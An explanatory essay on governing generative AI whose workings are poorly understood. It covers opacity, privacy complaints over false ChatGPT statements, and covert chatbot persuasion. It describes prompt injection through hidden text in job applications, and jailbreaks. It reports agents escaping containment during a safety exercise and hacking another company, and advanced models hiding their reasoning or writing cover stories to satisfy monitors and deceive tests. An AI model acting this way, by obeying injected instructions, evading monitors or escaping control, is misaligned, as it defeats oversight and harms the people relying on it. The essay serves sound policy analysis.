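# Governing AI systems whose workings are poorly understood

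## How generative AI is made and what about it is not understood

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text, images, computer code or actions in response to instructions. Its core is a model, a very large mathematical function that acquires its behaviour through training on data. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, and a goal that it can pursue through a series of actions without step-by-step instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

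Developers of generative AI models often cannot say why a model gave a particular answer, or what it will do in a situation that nobody has tried. People disagree about how much this matters for law and policy. Societies already govern many things that few people understand, and some kinds of gaps in knowledge about AI have more to do with trade secrets or timing than with science.

### Training

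A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this by turning the text into numbers and passing them through many layers of arithmetic. Another set of numbers, called weights, determines what this arithmetic does to any input. A large model has billions of weights. Before training, they are random and the model's predictions are useless.

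Training changes the weights. The developer collects an enormous body of text, and a training program runs the model over one passage after another. At each position the program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and computes a penalty, or loss:

loss = −ln p(next token | preceding text)

Suppose the passage reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6; at a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. The program then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training on trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well, though nobody has chosen any individual weight. The usual explanation for why such simple training produces broad abilities is that some internal representation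 of chemistry or law helps the model predict the next token of a chemistry textbook or a court judgment. Many image generators are instead trained to remove noise from pictures, but the result is also a large set of weights.

After this initial training, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on feedback. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a separate scoring model to predict these preferences, and the training program then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. In another method, the model attempts mathematics or programming tasks that a computer can check, and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific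 survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

Training on feedback changes the same weights that training on prediction produced, without adding a list of rules that someone could look up. A company may write down principles for how it wants its model to behave and use them in training, but the weights still determine what the model does.

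In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. When a generative model summarises a financial document, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it uses certain words rather than others. Amodei borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions that shape a model, as a gardener does for a plant, but cannot predict exactly what will form.

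This contrast can be overstated, since large conventional programs also behave in ways their programmers did not expect, and no single engineer knows the whole of an operating system. But an engineer who finds a fault in such a program can usually trace it to lines that somebody wrote, and change them. In a comment on a blog post by the philosopher Schliesser (2026), *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, an operations researcher compared three kinds of model by how well an expert can account for their results. With a traditional optimisation model, the expert can show how the inputs led to the result. With a machine-learning model built for one purpose, the expert has to rely on statistics of past performance, but knows which question the training was meant to answer. Language models are trained to predict text, then tuned to a company's own measures,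 and then used on whatever problems users bring. This description of language models is a little overstated, since companies now train them directly on mathematics and programming, though no company trains on everything that users ask.

### What developers know

Developers know a good deal about the models they make. They choose the architecture (the arrangement of the layers), the broad type of data and the training algorithm. They have access to every weight and could record every multiplication the model performs. They can also measure average performance. If a model answers 95 per cent of a large set of questions correctly, its developer can expect about five errors in the next hundred questions of the same sort.

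A developer cannot tell from the average which five, or why. The developer can ask the model to explain an answer, but the same process generates the explanation, which may not match the arithmetic that produced the answer. Researchers who study model internals have begun to trace some outputs to their causes, but far from all.

Developers also do not know in advance which abilities a model has. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. How well a model does one task is a poor guide to how well it does another. Early in 2026, leading systems could answer expert science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

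Behaviour in new conditions is even harder to predict, because a measured average holds only for cases like those in the test. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its sale of shares, warned that increasingly autonomous AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Companies draft such warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so this one does not indicate how likely the harm is, but it does show that Anthropic was unwilling to tell investors it could rule out the harm.

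### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when the people who need to follow its reasons for acting cannot do so. *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, separates three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy. A lender may refuse to reveal how it calculates credit scores because the formula is a trade secret. The second is lack of technical skill. A benefit claimant might receive the full code of the program that rejected the claim but be unable to read it. The third is the scale and nature of machine learning itself, which Burrell illustrates with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe the task as looking for loops and straight strokes, but the network's internal units do not divide the work that way, so even an expert who inspects them finds no steps that resemble a reason for the network's answer.

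The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure ends secrecy, and hired experts can make up for a lack of skill, but neither helps much with the digit network. Yet a person affected by a system may be unable to tell which case applies. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points out that withheld information and complexity differ in law but have a similar effect, since both leave people without reasons they can assess.

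Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell to distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it given enough time, but it has too many weights or its maker replaces it before anyone can finish the analysis. It is opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. They hold that generative AI is opaque in both ways. Their grounds for calling it opaque in principle seem too weak. One is that the mathematics governing a system may not yet be known, but further research could change that.

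An older definition, from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, makes this dependence on time explicit. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that matters for knowing its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. In his view, most simulations are essentially opaque because they run through more steps than any human or group of humans could check. To illustrate a related difficulty, he quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The output would be a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

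A complete log of a language model at work is like Weinberg's tape. An engineer can look up any single multiplication but lacks a description, in terms people can use, of what the multiplications do together. Knowing the elements of a process is therefore not quite the same as understanding it. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition of opacity is too narrow, and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. The idea of degrees is more useful for governing AI, because a regulator seldom needs to know everything about a process but does need to be able to find out enough in time to act.

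Schliesser builds this into his own version, in which a process is opaque when the responsible decision-maker cannot survey its steps in a timely manner. He writes that neither users nor engineers can do this for a language model. One reader objected that hardly anyone knows how a refrigerator works either. Another replied, rightly it seems, that the test is whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the cause of a failure. Dairy experts can work out why a batch of milk spoiled, but there may be no expert who can do the same for a language model.

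### Unknown workings and unknown effects

The ignorance described so far concerns how a technology works. Not knowing how it will affect the world is a separate problem, and either can occur without the other. The engineers of early motor cars understood the engine well but had no way to foresee smog. The maker of a translation model can measure how often it mistranslates without knowing how it translates.

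David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of unknown effects in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. These conditions rarely hold at the same time. In 1908 the car's design and use were easy to change, but nobody could predict its effects on air or social life. Later everybody could see the effects, but by then, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI, the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data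 may leave society exposed.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little cost. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, stress that he made other proposals that later writers neglect, such as keeping several technical options open so that society does not come to rely on one. Croy finds the advice to prefer correctable decisions circular. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and to judge how much to spend on it, one must predict how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought impossible. No one in 1908, for example, could have priced a programme to monitor exhaust fumes. Croy more modestly suggests making sure that some of the options under development are easy to reverse.

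Past experience also gives reason to doubt the bleakest reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of experience and finds many dangers that industrial democracies brought under reasonable control. Sometimes a new technology did harm in a familiar way, as when a new industrial process released known pollutants. In civil aviation, risk calculations were imperfect, but competent organisations ran the systems and built in redundancy. Control came more slowly where scientists discovered a new way of causing harm, such as the destruction of ozone by chlorofluorocarbons. The article also predicts trouble with loosely defined technologies, which it says include AI. By this reasoning, the novelty of generative AI is less of an obstacle to control than it seems where the technology does harm in familiar ways.

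But not knowing how a system works can make its effects harder to know too. Chemists can work out much of what a new engine will emit from its fuel. There is no comparable way to calculate a model's behavior from its weights, so people mostly learn how it behaves by trying it. They may also learn less from its failures. Air crash investigators reconstruct causes from wreckage and flight recorders, and Schliesser notes that language models have no equivalent of the recorder. He nonetheless thinks that these models intensify an old problem of government rather than create a new one, since states have always had to manage ignorance, including ignorance of their own bureaucracies. A reader replied that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why an office acted as it did, but no auditor can do this for a model. Schliesser was sympathetic but would not rule out that such auditing may become possible.

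### Five tasks of governing

Governability is a society's ability to do five things with a technology: learn what it does, set rules for it, detect breaches, correct or stop it, and hold someone responsible. These do not all require the same knowledge. For example, a hospital might use a model to summarise patient records, and the summaries might occasionally leave out an allergy.

Comparing summaries with records is enough to show that the system makes this error and how often, although knowing the cause would help to predict which patients are at risk. A rule can refer to the cause, the error rate or how doctors use the summaries. For example, a regulator might require doctors to read the original record before they prescribe. Detecting breaches of a rule requires someone who has access to the records and a reason to check them.

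Not knowing how the model works starts to matter when the supplier tries to correct the fault. The supplier can retrain the model until the known errors disappear, but cannot be sure that similar ones have gone. The hospital can stop the model without understanding its weights, provided that it can still work without the model and someone is in a position to intervene. Wood and Rebera give a starker example. If an opaque system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, a human who reviews the footage can disregard the alert, but if the same system steers an autonomous weapon beyond its operators' range, there may be no one who can halt the attack.

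If an AI system's error injures a patient, someone has to decide whether the supplier, the hospital or the doctor should be held responsible. That may depend on what each could have foreseen, which is harder to prove when the error is unexplained. People may also want reasons for a decision that harmed them. Abiri argues that where nobody can explain an individual output, published principles for the whole system and a real chance to appeal can partly replace an explanation.

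People disagree about how much these tasks depend on knowing why a model acts as it does. Amodei and others hold that people cannot reliably control powerful models until they can explain the models' behaviour from their internal workings. Critics answer that society can govern AI based on its effects, as it does with other technologies it only partly understands. Others argue that AI companies already have much of the missing knowledge, or would if they looked for it, and that the law should make them hand it over.

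## How its risks differ from privacy, security and misinformation problems

Societies had rules and habits for handling personal data, securing computers and countering false information long before generative AI, and regulators now apply them to this technology. How well they fit depends on who causes a harm, where the fault lies, how people detect it and what remedy exists. The answers have hardly changed for some harms from generative AI, but for others the old remedy fails because the thing it was meant to act on does not exist.

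### Privacy

Suppose a credit agency's file lists a debt that a customer never had. Somebody at the agency or a lender entered it, and that entry is the error. The customer can find it by asking for a copy of the file, and the agency can then correct or erase it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes these steps legal rights. These rights can work badly in practice because companies pass data on and errors survive in the copies, but someone could still find and change each copy.

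Regulators can assess part of the privacy problem with generative AI without knowing how the models work. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), four Canadian regulators found that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had collected too much personal information for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and without valid consent. More than 99 per cent of the material for initial training came from publicly accessible websites, including social media and discussion forums. The findings depended on what OpenAI had collected and what people could reasonably expect.

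The fit is much worse when a model produces a false statement about someone. Fortune (2025) reported that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen of Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered, falsely, that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody wrote this story, and presumably no training document contained it. The model computed it token by token from the same weights that produce its correct answers. Holmen discovered it only because he happened to ask, and a neighbour or employer could have read the same answer without his knowing.

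noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, took his case to the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025, relying on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and train the model further so that inaccurate results stop. By then the symptom had already gone. ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information, and it no longer identified Holmen as a murderer. noyb nonetheless maintained that the false information remained in the system, as Dawn (2025) reported. That is hard to settle, because there is no entry to look up. A tester could switch off the web search and ask about Holmen many times. If the story came back, noyb would be right, but if it did not, the next wording of the question might still produce it.

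Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over the case as lead authority, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026.

An earlier noyb complaint concerned a much smaller error, a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT had given for a public figure. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that figure. According to the complaint, he asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and the company replied that it could not. It also did not disclose what data had led to the error. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb filed the complaint in Austria in April 2024, the Austrian authority attempted conciliation, and the case then moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. It was still pending in December 2025.

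Even finding out what personal data a company holds can be difficult. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns a different person, who had asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but would miss other passages about the same person. It found no trace of the complainant's address and promised to filter that person's verified data out of future training. The complainant did not answer the commission's last letter, so the commission treated the matter as resolved. This obstacle has little to do with how hard a model's weights are to interpret. Training text is an ordinary collection of files, which a company could presumably index better, though it would still struggle to tell apart people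 who share a name.

#### What unlearning can do

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a model after training. The sure way is to remove the data and retrain the model from scratch, which is far too expensive to do for every request. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights to make certain text less probable. In Holmen's case, noyb wants further training of this kind.

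OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model so that it no longer uses or generates specific personal information is not currently feasible. According to a summary of the regulators' report in PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, the influence of any one piece of data spreads across the weights and later adjustments compound it, so nobody can isolate it. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, because it would probably have to delete such information if it could. But the explanation fits how training works, since each new passage adjusts the same weights.

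Adjusting a model's weights can make a particular sentence rarer, and tests can confirm that it no longer appears in answers to the questions tried, but another question might still produce it. Unlearning has a more basic problem in a case like Holmen's, because it removes the influence of data and the murder story probably had no source. Removing every page that mentions him from the training data would leave the model with fewer facts about him, and perhaps just as likely to complete a sentence about him with something false.

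OpenAI therefore handles removal requests mostly without changing the model's weights. It adds a person's details to a blocklist that keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers, and it filters them from later training data. It has also developed a way to block single details about a public figure without blocking everything about that person, which seems close to what Schrems wanted. But it does these things only when it can verify that the information belongs uniquely to the person asking, which may be impossible for someone with a common name.

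Better models and web searches also reduce the number of errors. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites results from OpenAI's own tests. On questions about people designed to provoke fabrications, a range of models without web access averaged 41 per cent accuracy. On another test, which checks each factual claim in short biographies written by the model, a version of GPT-5 got 3.7 per cent of claims wrong without web access and 1.0 per cent wrong with it. The two tests differ, so comparing their results does not show how much the models improved. Each biography also makes many claims, so even with web access, well over one biography in a hundred may contain an error.

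European law has not settled whether such measures are enough. A task force of EU data protection authorities concluded that OpenAI's efforts did not satisfy the accuracy principle, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR breaches. But the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

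### Security

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form straight into a query, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database carry out a command. Security engineers call this SQL injection. An attacker causes the harm, but the fault lies in lines of code that an engineer can find and rewrite. The engineer can fix it completely with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with gaps in it and sends the visitor's text separately, as values for the gaps. The database then never treats the text as a command.

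In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score job applications. An applicant could include hidden text telling the model to recommend an interview. David C, who wrote the paper and is a technical director at the centre, thinks the resemblance to SQL injection misleads developers into expecting the same kind of fix.

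Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values differently, but a language model does not make this distinction. The recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it computes the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to give priority to their own instructions, or mark outside text as data. Both make attacks harder but not impossible. Filters that look for suspicious phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix as thorough as the one for SQL injection. That judgement is about current language models, and a different design might separate instructions from outside text.

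He recommends assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting the damage. A model that reads emails from strangers should not have access to any tool that its owner would not give to a stranger. Ordinary software, which engineers understand, can enforce this limit. Engineers can also log what the model does and watch for failed attempts to use its tools. If the remaining risk is too high, the organisation should not use a language model for the task. An organisation can therefore secure such a system without understanding the weights, but an assistant that may not act on the emails it reads is much less useful.

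Security has always had to deal with people believing forged messages, a weakness that nobody can patch. Companies accept that an employee will sometimes fall for one, so they require a second signature on large payments. Prompt injection brings a similar weakness into software. It may be worse in one respect, because a wording that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others, while a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next.

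David C also fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, because companies are now building generative AI into most of their applications. Attackers were using SQL injection by the late 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

### Misinformation

Earlier concern about false information focused on who wrote it and which channels spread it. A propagandist invents a story and a network of accounts repeats it. Because the story is public, journalists can rebut it, and investigators can sometimes trace the accounts. Generative AI makes the propagandist's work easier. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly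 caused the stock market to fall. As with earlier propaganda, someone chose to make the picture and post it.

A model can also produce falsehoods that nobody intended. NIST calls this confabulation (more commonly "hallucination") and describes it as a natural result of how developers design these models. When the training text contains many consistent statements of a fact, the probable continuation is usually true. But for an obscure person or a minor court case, an invented detail can be as probable as the real one, and it appears in the same confident tone. Unlike a lie, a confabulation has no motive for an investigator to look for and isn't part of a story that someone has to keep consistent. Other people also have little chance to notice the error because it appears in a private conversation. Asking the model to check itself may not help. When the Canadian regulators tested ChatGPT, it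 wrongly linked an academic to a research project and repeated the claim when asked to confirm it.

#### Persuasion

People also worry that chatbots could change opinions on a large scale through private conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. These debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the models moved them by 4.6 points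 more than the debaters did.

Much of the gap seems to come from how much text the models produced. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had by then practised against the AI. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. How much participants thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had actually made up.

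In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a model raised it by 21.3 pence. But when the researchers asked again about the policy proposals five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving after about four and a half months.

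These participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would argue with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. This continued for eight weeks. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

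The open conversation shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of hidden argument shifted it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed a small effect from the hidden argument, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. The arguments were also brief, and participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings did not change their minds more than others. On average, participants who received the hidden arguments rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, which suggests that some of them noticed.

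A determined company could do more than this, and even a one-point shift could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot restrained to avoid suspicion, and changed only its written instructions, not its training. On the other hand, they paid people to use it at least ten times a week, and they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. The two studies' results are compatible, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive a model is once an argument begins, while Velez and colleagues found that people seldom get into arguments with it in ordinary use.

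Covert persuasion of this sort also has a clear cause, a hidden instruction that somebody wrote and that anyone with access can read. The obstacle is secrecy, but outsiders could detect the effect without disclosure by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers over time, as Velez and colleagues suggest. The same comparison might reveal a political slant that came from the training data, but there would be no instruction to find and perhaps no one who intended the slant.

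| Problem | Who causes the harm | Where the fault lies | How people detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entry in a database | Whoever entered it | The entry | The person asks for a copy | Correct or erase it |
| False statement about a person from a model | No author | The weights | Someone happens to ask | Block the output, add web search, retrain |
| SQL injection | An attacker | Lines of code | Code review and testing | Parameterised queries |
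| Prompt injection | An attacker | No separation of instructions from data | Test attacks and logs | Limit the model's access; no full repair |
| Human disinformation | Authors and distributors | The message and its spread | Public posts, traceable accounts | Removal, rebuttal |
| Confabulation | No liar | The weights | The user checks | Cited sources, better training |

### What has little precedent

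Some features of generative AI do not fit any of these older problems well. One is that people discover what a model can do only after training it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) uses policing to explain how this differs from earlier AI. A program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend has one task. Its developers must define a correct answer before they can train it, and they can then count its errors and compare them between ethnic groups. Building the program therefore produces much of the evidence that a regulator needs. A general-purpose model, by contrast, will attempt anything that a user can describe. A police officer can get the model that drafts emails to summarise a witness statement by writing one instruction, even if nobody has ever measured how well it does this.

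Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of such models until better evidence exists. But a force could choose one use and measure it, as the hospital in the earlier example could compare its summaries with the records. They would reply that a summary has no single correct version and may mislead even if every sentence in it is true. This is a serious problem for judging overall quality, but less so for faults that a checker can count, such as a missing name or a wrong date.

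In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues observed that developers can forecast quite well how far a larger model's loss will fall, but not which abilities it will gain. Further training on a narrow task can also unexpectedly change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. As a result, official assessments go out of date quickly. In July 2024 NIST cited studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offers. By 2025 several companies were adding safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would give more help than that.

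A single flaw can also spread widely. In 2021 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" for a model on which others build many products, and warned that those products inherit its defects. NIST describes these models as potential "single points of failure". A hospital, a bank and a police force may buy software from three suppliers and not know that all three products rely on the same model. Relins and Birks add that a supplier's packaging can make such a product look like a tool for one purpose, even though it retains the underlying model's tendencies.

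A flaw in a shared AI model, like a flaw in a popular code library, affects thousands of products. The library's maintainers can publish a corrected version and say exactly what changed. The model's developer can improve every product at once by retraining the model, but cannot be sure what else the retraining has altered, so suppliers have to test their products again.

Agents add a further difficulty because they can take harmful steps that neither their user nor their developer asked for. Prompt injection and disinformation are deliberate, but an agent may cause harm when no one involved has bad intentions. Older machines have also harmed people without anyone intending it, but an industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer specified, so investigators can compare what it did with what it was supposed to do. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and investigators often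 have no list of permitted steps to compare them with.

### What NIST counts as new

NIST's guide covers twelve risks that are "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI. Its definitions do not mark which are unique and which are exacerbated, but their wording suggests that seven are old harms made easier to cause or larger in scale: access to knowledge about weapons, violent or hateful content, bias, disinformation, cyberattacks, copying of protected works, and abusive imagery. For most of these, NIST writes of "eased" production or "lowered" barriers. In such cases there is usually still a human offender, and there are still laws against the offence.

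The other five are confabulation, data privacy, environmental impact, people's over-reliance on AI systems, and products with untraceable components. Most of these also existed before in some form. Confabulation is the most plausibly new, since NIST attributes it to how the models generate text rather than to misuse. The list also combines old and new risks under single headings, such as information security, which covers both easier hacking and prompt injection, an attack on the model itself.

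NIST's list of risks has no heading for agents that act outside their instructions. NIST chose to include only risks that had evidence behind them in mid-2024, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, mentions models that pursue hidden goals, but only as a possible longer-term concern. Neither list should be read as an assessment of the agents that companies use now.

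### Social media feeds as a precedent

Social media raised a similar problem of responsibility years earlier. The programs that choose what appears in a person's feed are also products of machine learning. No employee decides to show a particular post to a particular teenager, and the company may be unable to explain why its program did so. If the teenager comes to harm, the post's author can blame the feed, and the company can blame the author or the user's own choices. Relins and Birks note that scholars were warning in 2014 that automation can spread a single flaw to many people at once. Opaque selection and large-scale harm therefore predate generative AI, and governments that found feeds hard to regulate have reason to expect the same difficulty with it.

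The precedent is weaker for content. Every post in a feed has an author, even if anonymous, and a stored copy that the company can delete. A feed could have spread a rumour that Holmen was a murderer, but somebody would have had to start it. Autocomplete in search engines comes closer, since it could attach a damaging word to a person's name without anyone having made the accusation. But it produced only short phrases, which the operator could suppress one at a time. That is harder with a chatbot, which can tell the same false story in many different ways.

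Responsibility is simpler in one respect when a false story has no human author. When a rumour spreads on social media, a court may have to divide the blame between the person who wrote it, the people who shared it and the company whose program promoted it. In Holmen's case, OpenAI trained the model, ran the service and was the only party that could change the answer. It is fairly clear whom he should complain to, but much less clear what OpenAI could have foreseen or can be made to fix.

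## The case that control requires understanding

Many people who work on AI believe that society cannot reliably control powerful models until somebody understands how they work. They give three reasons. Nobody can list what a model might do, because its behaviour in each situation was never written down. Tests can reveal many kinds of unexpected behaviour, but they are worst at revealing deception. Until researchers can find evidence inside a model, people will keep disagreeing about how large the danger is, which makes it hard to win political support for addressing it. People who accept this argument still want very different responses, from more research to a worldwide ban.

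### The argument step by step

In April 2025, Amodei traced many of the worries about generative AI to its opacity. Because nobody programmed a model's behaviour line by line, its developer can neither predict unintended harmful actions nor rule them out. Amodei applies the same reasoning to misuse through jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Developers can find jailbreaks only by trial, so even after blocking a thousand, they do not know how many are left.

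This does not by itself show that control is impossible. A bank cannot list everything a new employee might do either, so it limits what the employee can sign. On prompt injection, David C similarly advises restricting what a model can access, and this advice applies whatever the weights contain. But companies want agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and such agents need broad access. Restrictions can also fail. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

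Deception is harder to deal with than other unexpected behaviour. Here, a model deceives if its outputs lead people to expect behaviour different from what it will do when the stakes are real. Amodei thinks training could unintentionally produce both deception and a tendency to seek power. Developers look for deception by talking to their models. He compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but is unreliable.

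An invented example shows why. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model will misbehave once it has real power. A well-behaved model would pass the developer's tests 99 per cent of the time, and a badly behaved one only 20 per cent of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lowers the chance that it is a bad one to about 2 per cent:

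P(bad | pass) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.02

But a badly behaved model that can recognise a test might pass 95 per cent of the time. A pass then leaves the chance that the model is badly behaved at 9.6 per cent, barely lower than before the test. Running more tests of the same kind adds little, because the model would pass those for the same reason. Evidence from inside the model might help if deceptive and honest models differ internally even when they give the same answers.

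The reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act has given developers a partial substitute for such evidence, because people or other programs can check it for signs of trouble. These checks may be getting less useful. Citing unnamed sources, Mills reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that the most advanced internal models at the two companies sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" that satisfies the monitor. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of models at Anthropic, wrote that auditing them was "starting to get really hard" and that researchers would need new techniques, for example from interpretability, to keep up (quoted in Axios, *AI creators race to understand their creations*, 2026).

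The last step is about politics. In April 2025 Amodei saw no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in realistic conditions. He knew of experiments in which models lied, but most involved somewhat artificial training. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions. Nobody could catch a model "red-handed", as he put it, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence.

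Given events since then, Amodei seems to have been wrong that political support would probably have to wait for evidence from inside the models. The politicians and campaigners who now want to stop frontier AI mostly cite what models have done. A September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes messages that the escaped OpenAI agents sent one another, such as "We should obey collective". Investigators could read these messages without any special tools because the agents wrote them in English. Future agents may not leave such readable records, especially if models are learning to conceal their reasoning.

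### Amodei's answer

Amodei wants interpretability to mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful. His long-term goal is a "brain scan" for finished models that would be highly likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and gaps in ability. A developer would scan a model, retrain it to correct any problems found, and scan it again.

In a footnote he adds that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the results of the scan. Training would then reward whatever made the scan look clean, which could be better behaviour or a fault in a form that the scan misses. Similarly, an exam stops measuring what pupils know if their teacher drills them on its questions. Even using the scan too often to guide other changes would gradually make it less reliable.

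Amodei saw a race between this research and the development of more powerful models. He expected systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" perhaps as early as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He said he would bet strongly that a reliable scan was possible within five to ten years. Anthropic's less demanding goal was to detect most problems in models by 2027. Whether the research is on schedule is disputed.

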